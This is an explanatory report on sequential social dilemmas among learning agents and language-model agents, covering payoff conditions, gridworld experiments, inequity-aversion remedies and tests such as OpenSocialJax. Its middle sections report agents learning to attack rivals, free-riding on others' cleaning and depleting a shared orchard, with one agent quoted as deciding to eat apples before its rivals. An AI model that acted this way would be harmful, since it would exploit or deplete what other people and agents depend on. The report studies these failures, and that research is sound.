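# Sequential social dilemmas among automated systems that share an environment with people and other firms' agents

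## What a sequential social dilemma is

A sequential social dilemma is a situation, played out over many steps, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Game theorists have studied the one-step version since the 1950s, mostly in the form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the many-step version in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), where they studied learning programs in simple video games. Researchers now apply the model to machines that share an environment with people and other firms' machines, such as self-driving cars.

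A self-driving car is in the slower lane of a busy road. A gap opens in the faster lane, just long enough for the car to fit if the driver behind the gap brakes. The car can move into the gap or stay in its lane. Moving saves the passenger a few seconds, but it delays the driver behind by a few seconds and perhaps delays others more as the braking passes back along the lane. Human drivers on the same road face this choice all day, and so do cars that run on another company's software. If all of them push into short gaps, each may lose more time to the others' lane changes than it gains from its own.

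The engineers who build the car decide how it behaves but don't control the rest of the traffic. Their car, or their whole fleet, is the controlled agent. A co-player is any other car or person whose behaviour affects the controlled agent's reward and whom the controlled agent affects in turn. Whether they are in a dilemma depends on what each outcome is worth to each of them.

### Four payoffs

Reduce the situation to two players who each make one choice, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe it. Both players get R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo and colleagues, who took the formulation from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, count the game as a social dilemma when all of these hold:

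1. R > P: both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which the field calls greed, or P > S, which it calls fear, or both.

The fourth condition gives players a motive to defect, which can be greed, fear, or both. A player motivated by greed defects to exploit the other's cooperation, while one motivated by fear defects because the other might defect too, and cooperating alone would be worse. The three standard games differ only in which of these motives are present.

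| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

"Stable" here means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone; Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, give the same equilibria for the three games. (Chicken and Stag Hunt also have an equilibrium in which the players randomise.)

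In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1, though each could have had 3. If the values of R and T are swapped, so that mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and defecting against a cooperator gives 3, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, and players have no reason to cheat a partner they trust. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together but settle for smaller prey if either doubts the other.

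Swapping S and P in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, as when two cars head for one gap and neither gives way. But T + S is then 5 + 1, which equals 2R, so the third condition fails because players who took turns defecting would do as well as players who always cooperated. The condition holds if T is lowered to 4, the value Leibo and colleagues use.

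These differences affect what a single designer can achieve. In a Stag Hunt, other players have reason to cooperate with a car if they can rely on it to cooperate too. In Chicken, a car that others can rely on to give way gets S at every meeting, while the other player gets T.

So far both players have had the same four payoffs, but a robotaxi and a commuter will have different ones. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) require the inequalities to hold for each player's own payoffs, with greed present for both players or fear present for both. They give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction and so serves five extra years in every outcome. The prisoner with the conviction always serves longer than the other. Even when he betrays a silent partner, he serves five years and the partner serves three. Despite these unequal stakes, each prisoner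 still faces a Prisoner's Dilemma in terms of his own possible sentences.

### From a move to a policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step a program, called the agent, observes its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, its reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The choice of γ can determine whether restraint raises this total. Suppose a car that leaves a gap loses 1 unit of reward now but gains 3 ten steps later because traffic is smoother. The later gain counts as 2.7 now if γ is 0.99, which is more than the loss,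 but only 0.3 if γ is 0.8, which is less.

A Markov game extends this to several agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everybody's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the game reached the current state. Usually each agent also observes only part of the state, as a car detects only what its sensors reach. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such games by their rewards. The agents may share one reward, their rewards may sum to zero so that one agent's gain is another's loss, or their motives may be mixed. Social dilemmas belong to the mixed kind. Each agent's payoff depends on every agent's policy, and these policies may all be changing at once. An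 independent learner, which trains on its own reward alone, treats the other agents as part of the environment.

In the two-player table, cooperating is a single move, but no single move on a road counts as cooperating. A car that brakes lightly beside a gap may be starting to make room or responding to brake lights further ahead, and an observer can tell which only from what the car does over the next several seconds and in similar situations. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies rather than to single moves. They add that cooperativeness comes in degrees, that each player can often see what the other has begun to do before committing itself, and that both must act on partial information. A car also has to learn how to carry out its choice, because making room smoothly and forcing a merge both take skill.

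Their formal definition consists of a Markov game, a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting policies. For a given starting state and one policy from each set, R is each player's long-run discounted payoff when both follow the cooperative policy, and P is the payoff when both follow the defecting one. When one player cooperates and the other defects, S is the cooperator's payoff and T is the defector's. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these four numbers satisfy the inequalities above. To form the two sets, an analyst picks a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

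A road or a market is therefore a dilemma only for particular policies and starting states. An analyst who changes the thresholds may find a different game, or none.

In a game of any complexity, the four payoffs are too hard to calculate, so researchers estimate them by simulation. Leibo and colleagues trained agents under conditions that produced gentle policies and under conditions that produced aggressive ones. They then drew policies from the two groups, played them against each other for an episode, and entered each player's total reward in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, called an empirical payoff matrix. They repeated this until the average in each cell settled. The matrix doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn, so two games can produce the same matrix even if cooperation is easier to learn than defection in one and harder in the other.

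Real traffic does not allow such replays, so *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) estimates payoffs from recorded driving in a situation very like the gap described above. The researchers extracted 7,636 lane changes from recordings made by the self-driving cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. A clustering algorithm divided the lane-changing cars into two groups by features such as duration, sideways acceleration and speed gained, and the researchers labelled the slower, smoother group cooperative. They did the same for the cars directly behind the gap, where the cooperative group was the one that braked. For each type of encounter, they then fitted the payoffs that would make the observed behaviour most likely, assuming that drivers choose the better option more often than the worse one but not always.

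When they applied the inequalities to each car separately, about 4% of lane-changers and 11% of the cars behind faced a social dilemma, mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Both cars faced one in only 33 of the 7,636 events, all of them between human drivers. Under the stricter rule of Demir and colleagues, only those 33 events would qualify as social dilemmas.

That is a small number, and it is weak evidence about traffic in general. The sample contains only lane changes that took place, so it omits cars that left a gap alone. The recordings include no encounter between two automated cars. The payoffs are inferred from behaviour, not measured from delay or danger, and the fitted model predicted individual outcomes only moderately well. Chung and colleagues present the study as a method because the data contain inaccuracies. A two-car payoff table also leaves out everyone further back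 in the lane. Still, the study is a useful warning that two drivers can get in each other's way without being in a dilemma, so the payoffs have to be checked.

### Many players

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, a graph that the economist Thomas Schelling devised in the 1970s. It has one curve for a player's payoff from cooperating and another for the payoff from defecting, both plotted against the number of other players who cooperate.

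Suppose that five companies run cars in the same city centre, and each can program its cars to stay out of short gaps. Doing so costs a company 2 minutes per trip, and the smoother traffic saves 1 minute for each of the five, itself included. (The numbers are invented.)

| Other companies that hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved by a company that holds back | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
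| Minutes saved by a company that pushes in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set out three conditions for the many-player case. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect (here 3 against 0). A cooperator must do better among cooperators than alone among defectors (3 against −1). Defecting must yield more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). In this example defecting yields 1 minute more however many others cooperate, so both motives are present. The survey by Mu and colleagues swaps these two labels. The many-player form has no counterpart to the condition 2R > T + S, so it is slightly looser. The failed version of Chicken above, with T at 5, would satisfy it.

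Du and colleagues also use the diagram to find the minimum viable coalition, which is the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everyone defected. In the example it is three, because three companies that hold back gain 1 minute each, compared with nothing if nobody holds back. The two companies that stay out gain 3 minutes each, which is why such a coalition is hard to keep together.

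Hughes and colleagues produced diagrams of this sort experimentally by taking the choice away from some agents. In a harvesting game, where apples grow back only if enough remain nearby, they barred some agents from picking in sparse areas. In a cleaning game, where apples grow only if someone clears waste from the water supply, they removed some agents' ability to clean. They could do this because they controlled every agent in the games, whereas a car company controls only its own fleet.

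The two games also represent two kinds of problem. In a commons problem, such as sharing road space, a player is tempted to take a private benefit that depletes something everyone shares, and cooperating means abstaining. In a public-goods problem, a player must give up some private benefit to supply something everyone shares, and cooperating means contributing. For example, one company's cars might detect a hazard and warn all other drivers. The numbers in the table would fit either kind of problem, but a lone cooperator's position can be quite different in the two. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put recent language models into extended versions of the cleaning and harvesting games. When different models played together, one cooperative agent kept the public good going at a loss to itself. In the harvesting game, no amount of restraint by one agent stopped the others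 from exhausting the resource.

Both games are also intertemporal in the sense of Hughes and colleagues, meaning that a defecting policy is always best over a short enough horizon. Because the harm comes later, a learning agent must connect a loss with something it did many steps before, a difficulty that the one-step table does not capture.

### Externalities and the price of anarchy

An externality is a benefit or harm from an action that falls on someone other than whoever chose it. In the example, a company that holds back loses a net 1 minute and saves the others 4. Every social dilemma contains externalities, but an externality alone is not enough to create one. The four inequalities cover only the players' payoffs. The players' cooperation may also help or hurt people outside the game. For example, customers lose when sellers cooperate by keeping prices high.

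The price of anarchy is the total loss when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest total loss possible. If selfish choice can lead to more than one stable outcome, as in a Stag Hunt, the convention is to use the worst one. Suppose each of the five companies has 6 minutes of delay per trip when all push in and 3 minutes when all hold back. The totals are 30 and 15 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 2.

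The ratio depends on the starting delay as well as the time saved. If the delay had started at 30 minutes, the same 3-minute savings would give 150 divided by 135, or about 1.1. A ratio above 1 also does not establish a dilemma, because it compares total delays, not each driver's delay. The lowest total might require some drivers to take a longer route so that the rest save time, and those drivers would be better off if everyone chose selfishly.

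### Three things that resemble a dilemma

In a pure coordination failure, the players want the same outcome but fail to reach it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of hazards from interacting AI systems, calls this miscoordination and distinguishes it from conflict, where the agents' goals differ. For example, two cars meet in a narrow street and both pull over to the same side. Neither driver gains from the blockage, and any convention about sides would end it. The test is whether anyone would profit by breaking such a convention once it was in force, as someone would in a Prisoner's Dilemma or in Chicken.

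The Stag Hunt is a borderline case. Nobody gains by breaking mutual cooperation there either, but it meets the formal definition because cooperating alone is risky, and this report counts it as the mildest kind of dilemma. Coordination problems can also occur within a dilemma. Leibo and colleagues mention a narrow corridor, where agents must coordinate for one to stand aside and let a partner through, and may also need to coordinate to block a rival.

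A one-sided externality arises when one party harms another and has nothing to gain from the other's restraint. A robotaxi that stops in a cycle lane to let out a passenger delays the cyclists and puts them at risk. If nothing the cyclists do makes much difference to the company, it doesn't gain from mutual cooperation, so R > P fails for the company. The conditions have to be checked for each player separately, because unequal payoffs alone don't make R > P fail. The prisoner with a previous conviction had worse payoffs than his partner but still stood to gain from cooperation. Reciprocal strategies, such as tit-for-tat in repeated play, don't influence the robotaxi company because the cyclists have no cooperation to withdraw, but a fine or a rule can change its payoffs.

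The last case is a technical fault. A car loses its data connection and stops in the middle of a junction, blocking everyone, including its own passenger. The car's owner gains nothing from this and would want it fixed whatever the other drivers did, so there is no temptation and no dilemma, although to a bystander the car may seem to be refusing to give way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likewise sets aside failures that come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives.

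A fault can change category. If a repair is expensive and most of the delay falls on other people, a company may decide to leave the fault unrepaired, and the blocked junction then becomes an externality the company has chosen. If several companies make the same decision and their cars keep blocking one another, the situation can become a dilemma.

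## Learning agents in games with a shared resource

The first experiments on sequential social dilemmas used gridworlds, which are simple video games on a grid of squares. In these games, researchers can set how scarce a resource is, what players can do to one another and how each is rewarded, and then see what the players learn to do.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two such games in 2017. In Gathering, two players collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and a new one grows in its place after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. A hit earns no reward, so its only use is to give the shooter time alone with the apples. A player who fires the beam often counts as defecting.

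In Wolfpack, two players are wolves chasing a third, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are close enough. Hunting alone counts as defection, though a wolf that catches the prey alone still earns the smaller reward.

Each player was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how good each possible action is. Its estimate Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward it expects after taking action a in situation s. Experience corrects the estimate by this rule:

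Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In the rule, r is the reward from that step, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and η is a small number that sets how fast the player learns. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets measures how far the old estimate was from what the player has just experienced.

Under this rule, a player can learn to attack even though attacking earns no reward. Suppose the network's estimate for firing is 10, and a hit removes the rival, which leaves the player in a situation worth 20. With γ at 0.99, the new evidence is 0 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the estimate rises and the player fires more often. Both players were independent learners, so neither network contained a model of the other player.

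After 40 million steps of training, players fired the beam much more often when apples were slow to grow back or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early, and where the rate of firing changed later in training, it almost always rose. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when the joint reward was larger or when they could share it from further apart. Some met first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

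Leibo and colleagues then drew up empirical payoff matrices for both games. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The fear of being exploited is less obvious in this game than the temptation to exploit. Two aggressive players take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so it does worse than if it had fought back. Wolfpack produced all three standard games, depending on the settings.

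Changing the learners instead of the game gave some surprising results. A higher discount factor favoured restraint in the earlier example of a car that leaves a gap, but it favoured aggression in Gathering. According to Leibo and colleagues, this is probably because an attack takes time now and brings a benefit only later, so a short-sighted player gains little from it. The effect vanished when apples grew back faster than one player could pick them. In Wolfpack, wolves with a higher discount factor also hunted alone more often. A larger store of past experience to learn from made players less aggressive in Gathering, because it helped them to dodge more than it helped them to aim. It also made wolves hunt alone less often, because it gave them more practice at coordinating.

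Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks' ability to learn the harder policy in each game. In Gathering, a peaceful player can collect apples and almost ignore the other player, whereas an aggressive one has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier because hunting together requires keeping track of a partner.

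The same reasoning might apply to driving. Staying in the slower lane is easy, but getting into a short gap takes skill, so lane changing may be more like Gathering. Taking turns where two lanes merge requires coordination and may be more like Wolfpack. If so, better driving software could make cars pushier when changing lanes and more cooperative when merging.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Two learners compete in Gathering and hunt together in Wolfpack. Most later work uses Harvest and Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues ran with five learners. In Harvest, apples never grow back in a patch that players have picked bare. In Cleanup, each episode starts with just enough waste to stop apples from growing, so somebody must clean before anybody can eat. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the cleaner away from the apples.

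Players in both games can also fine each other with a beam. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the default settings, a fine takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the user. An apple is worth 1 point, so the target loses the value of 50 apples.

Independent learners do badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues found that theirs reached no good outcome for the group in either one. In Wei and colleagues' two-player version of Harvest, the players' combined reward rose early in training and then fell well below its peak, and hardly any apples were left by the end of an episode. The players were probably too unskilled at first to strip the patches and later learned to do it. In the two-player version of Cleanup, one player did all the cleaning and the other ate most of the apples in all ten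 training runs. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained five independent learners in each game, and the players' rewards all decayed in the same way.

One remedy is to give every player the group's average reward, which removes the conflict of interest. Wei and colleagues tried this in a harder version of Cleanup, where attempts to clean failed half the time. The combined reward rose from 0.12 to 0.18 per step, but one player still did all the cleaning in every run. Hughes and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem. An idle player receives the same reward as its partner that cleans, so it learns little from its reward about what to do differently.

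### Envy, guilt and influence

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a different remedy from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes. Under this model, called inequity aversion, player i in a group of N has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where r is a player's reward and the sums run over all the other players j. The first sum penalises a player for being behind others, and the second penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt.

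Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose an envious player has 2 points while each of four others has 4. Its shortfalls add up to 8, so its utility is 2 − (5/4) × 8 = −8. If a guilty player has 4 points while each of four others has 2, its utility is 4 − (0.05/4) × 8 = 3.9.

Players in a gridworld rarely eat at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals that fade over time:

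e(t) = γλe(t − 1) + r(t)

Here λ helps set how quickly old rewards fade. A player incurs the penalty at every step while the gap lasts, so a weight as small as 0.05 can matter.

Guilt directly reduces a free-rider's reward in Cleanup as soon as it pulls ahead, so it doesn't have to learn that its idleness leads to a shortage of apples many steps later. An envious player that has fallen behind can narrow the gap by using the beam to fine those ahead of it, and they learn to avoid the behaviour that attracts fines.

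The two kinds of aversion suited different games. Guilt increased cooperation in Cleanup, but envy did not. In Harvest, giving all five players guilt brought a small improvement, and giving them envy brought a much larger one. Envy worked in Harvest even when only one of the five players had it, whereas Hughes and colleagues say that guilt works only when sufficiently many players have it.

So one player out of five was enough in at least one case. But that player could fine the others fifty times what it lost by doing so, and could see everyone's running total. The other four were also still learning, so the fines could change their policies. A car company can't fine its rivals this way, and their software may not learn anything from an encounter with its cars.

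In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed social influence, a method that gives a player a bonus for having a causal effect on what other players do. It measures this effect by counterfactual reasoning, which estimates how another player would have acted if the first had done something else. According to Wei and colleagues, the bonus led to better coordination and meaningful communication. Influence can be uncooperative, though, as when one car forces another to brake. Gao and Ventresca list the experiments as having five players, but neither they nor Wei and colleagues say how many received the bonus. A company that can program only its own cars would need to know that number.

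### Altruism and unequal players

Wei and colleagues combined a concern for the other player's reward with a concern for equality. Each of their two players maximised

u = [aXᵖ + (1 − a)Yᵖ]^(1/p)

where X is the player's own discounted future reward and Y is its partner's. The number a sets how selfish the player is, and p sets how much it cares about equality. At p = 1 the formula is a simple weighted average, and lower values give more weight to whoever is worse off. With equal weights and p = 0.2, for example, rewards of 10 and 2 are worth only 4.8 together, while rewards of 6 and 6 are worth 6.

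In the harder version of Cleanup, both players learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two runs with inequity aversion and none with selfish players. The combined reward was 0.31 per step, versus 0.14 for inequity aversion. The result was weaker in the standard version, where both players cleaned in six of ten runs. The Harvest result was also favourable, but it came from a single random seed.

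Wei and colleagues made the players very altruistic by setting a to 0.3, so each player gave its partner's reward more than twice the weight of its own. Both players always had this changed reward, and they tended not to punish free-riders. An altruistic player paired with a selfish one would probably do most of the work.

Inequity aversion also causes problems when the players are unequal, because it penalizes any difference in reward as if somebody had behaved badly. Demir and colleagues tested this in a ten-player version of Harvest where five players earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Players from different groups who showed equal restraint would still end up with very different rewards. The beam in this version removes a player for 25 steps instead of fining it. Inequity aversion penalized the poorer players so heavily that they stopped moving, and the richer ones collected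 the remaining apples.

Demir and colleagues also tried social value orientation, a method that penalises a player when the ratio of others' rewards to its own strays from a target. They set the target to equality to produce fairness, but the poorer players learned to aim the beam at the richer ones, since removing a rich player narrows the gap.

Their correction is to measure each player against its own record:

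ê = (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min)

Here e is the player's running total, and e_min and e_max are its lowest and highest values so far in the episode. A poor player whose total has ranged from 0 to 5 and is now 4 scores 0.8. A rich player whose total has ranged from 0 to 15 and is now 12 also scores 0.8, and neither incurs a penalty. The researchers set the weight on the social part of each player's reward by hand, and can make it heavier for players with more power over the environment.

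With these corrections, the two groups in Harvest attacked each other less and conserved apples better. The corrections also helped in Coins, a two-player game where collecting a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose points. Selfish players picked up every coin and scored about zero on average, while players with the corrected form of inequity aversion learned to collect only coins of their own colour.

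The correction may miss a lasting injustice, because it compares a player that has done badly throughout an episode only with that player's own poor record. Demir and colleagues also removed the need for every player to see all rewards, by letting players pass on estimates to others they can see. This works if the estimates are honest, but a competitor might have reason to misreport them. Once again, every player in the experiments had the changed reward.

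Gao and Ventresca rewarded players in Harvest and Cleanup for the gains of particular neighbours in a network rather than those of the whole group. Changing which neighbours counted changed how often players attacked and how much they cleaned. This is a little like competition between fleets, where a company may have reason to make its cars help each other but not other companies' cars.

### Language models in the same games

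A language model can play these games without being trained on them, by reading a description of the situation and replying with an action. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early test of how such agents share a resource. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the results, societies of language-model agents often depleted the resource.

In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 on versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In Cleanup, agents combine tools in ordered pairs, and only 7 of the 16 possible pairs have any effect. In Harvest, an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness in a way the agents must discover. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of rules, so a model can't rely on having read about the right strategy. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules, and each agent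 carries its own notes from one trial to the next. The agents can't talk to each other, and each is told in its prompt that only the apples it eats count towards its score.

The table shows how well teams of five copies of each model did. "Best stage" is the ripeness at which an apple of that colour is worth most.

| Model | Points per agent, harvesting | Apples eaten at best stage | Cleaning, second trial to fifth |
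|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 72% | stayed high, slight decline |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 52% | fell |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 46% | fell |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 42% | fell |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 37% | fell |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 37% | slight decline |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 37% | rose as it learned the tools |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 35% | stayed high |

The models were good at working out the rules. In the cleaning game, most of them spent about a quarter to a third of the first trial testing tools, and very little of later trials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed 157 steps to get its first apple in the first trial and 47 on average in later trials. But knowing the rules was not enough to do well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each learned 76% of the apple values, yet Claude's agents took twice as large a share of their apples at the best stage.

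Cooperation got worse with experience. Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning using the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the work. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything. This number fell over the trials for every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B. The last column of the table is a better guide, because a fall may only mean that the agents have specialised. Four models cleaned less and earned less, which points to free-riding. In one team of GPT-6-Luna agents, one agent ate 39 apples without cleaning, while another cleared 49 squares of waste and ate nothing. A possible reason, based on the agents' notes, is that each agent sees only its own apples, so after a good trial it tends to credit its own harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the apples grow.

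In the harvesting game, no team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Claude's agents came closest because they waited for apples to regrow. Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, it died sooner, and almost all the agents had concluded that restraint didn't benefit them. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do", where the rivals were copies of the same model with the same instructions.

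Claude's agent was the only cooperator in Guo and colleagues' team of five different models. Their Schelling diagrams help to explain why it could sustain the cleaning game but not the supply of apples in the harvesting game. They made the diagrams by giving GPT-6-Luna agents either a selfish or a group-minded role. In the cleaning game, a lone cleaner among selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent did when nobody cleaned. This is greed without fear, as in Chicken, so a cooperator has reason to keep cleaning and the others have reason to let it. Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. In the harvesting game, both greed and fear were present, and other agents took most of the apples that Claude left on the tree. Claude kept choosing the most valuable apples but stopped leaving any to regrow.

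This differs from the earlier Harvest result, where one envious player out of five was enough to protect the commons. The two results are consistent if a single agent can protect a commons only when it has a strong enough sanction and is willing to use it. The beam in OpenSocialJax only sends an agent back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. One of Claude's agents tried the beam on the agent that was stripping the most trees and noted that one or two hits had not stopped that agent. Claude also had no special reward for punishing others.

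Guo and colleagues used only three sets of rules per game, so small differences in the table mean little. GovSim and OpenSocialJax are different games, so comparing their results doesn't measure how much models have improved since 2024. OpenSocialJax does show that stronger models can still exhaust a shared resource, though the strongest took longer to do it.

### From gridworlds to deployed systems

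In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the Gathering and Wolfpack work for general readers, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) suggested that such models might help people understand and control systems like traffic and the economy. None of the experiments above included a check against a deployed system, so the case for applying their findings to one rests on how similar the situations are.

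The early results depend heavily on the learners. Leibo and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and described them as a model of habit rather than deliberate choice. They wanted to find out what behaviour a given learning rule produces. The players had no goal except apples and could attack each other thousands of times at no risk to anyone. Cars from a company that tests them before release, and answers to regulators and passengers, may behave quite differently even where the payoffs are the same. The payoffs may also differ, since very few lane changes in the Waymo recordings that Chung and colleagues analysed put both drivers in a dilemma.

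The exact conditions under which aggression appeared, such as a particular rate of apple growth, are the results least likely to hold elsewhere. The reasoning behind some results is easier to apply. For instance, more capable agents will not necessarily cooperate more or less, so it makes sense to ask in any real case whether the cooperative or the uncooperative policy is harder to carry out.

OpenSocialJax is closer to practice in one way, because it tests some commercial models that companies can deploy as agents. But the models' behaviour in these tests partly reflects the prompt. A few sentences about caring for the group, or only for oneself, were enough to make the same model act as a cooperator or a defector in the Schelling diagrams. A business that deploys an agent writes its own prompt, and may well ask the agent to look after the business's interests.

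The remedies are harder to transfer to real systems than the failures. Most of them require every player to have the changed reward, and inequity aversion in its original form also requires each player to know what the others earn. Researchers can arrange both in a laboratory, but a robotaxi company can change only its own cars and usually can't see what other drivers gain from a trip.

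## Why controlling only one agent makes the problem harder

A car company controls only its own cars, so it has fewer options than a designer who writes the policy of every agent in the game.

### One designer for every agent

A designer who controls every agent faces an optimisation problem rather than a dilemma. If the aim is the highest total reward, the designer searches for the set of policies that produces it. The search may be difficult, but no agent can spoil the plan by pursuing its own reward, because each one runs the code it has.

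Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, tried this on Cleanup and Gathering. One language model wrote a short program for playing the game, then used the scores to revise it. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and tools and kept the changes that raised the score, a method known as autoresearch. Every agent in a game ran the same program, but the program took the agent's number as an input, so it could give different agents different jobs.

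In Cleanup, with ten agents and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writing their programs, the total reward rose from 1.93 per step under hand-written instructions to 3.20. The programs achieved this by making some agents clean all the time, and the worst-off agent finished a 1,000-step episode with about −211 points. When Gallego changed the target to the worst-off agent's score, the researcher model added a cleaning rota to the instructions. The worst-off agent then finished with about 290 points, while the total reward fell only slightly, to 3.16 per step.

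Gallego points out that cooperation of this kind is a joint optimum, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. This would matter as soon as one agent had a separate owner, because no owner would accept losing 211 points an episode so that other people's agents could collect apples. The rota is fairer but probably no more stable. It assigns duties by the clock and the agent's number, so if the tenth agent skipped its turn, the other nine would keep cleaning on schedule. The tenth would avoid losing 1 point per shot of the cleaning beam and could pick apples in the meantime. Gallego leaves games between agents with different programs to future work.

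### What the designer of one agent loses

The designer of one agent can't set the co-players' rewards, as most of the remedies for Harvest and Cleanup require. If only the controlled agent has an altruistic reward, it may become an unconditional cooperator, which others can exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, measured this effect in a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two language-model agents divide some coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1, so they have to talk to find out whose hand wins. Over many rounds, both do best by telling the truth and letting the coins go to whoever values them more. Piche and colleagues trained some agents on the sum of both players' rewards and others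 on their own reward alone. The table shows what each kind of agent earned per round.

| | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the sum | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Agent trained on its own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 |

This empirical payoff matrix describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it, is only 0.7. Fear, the loss from cooperating with a selfish partner instead of being selfish too, is 10. A designer with one agent to program would have little reason to exploit others in this game and a strong reason to avoid being exploited.

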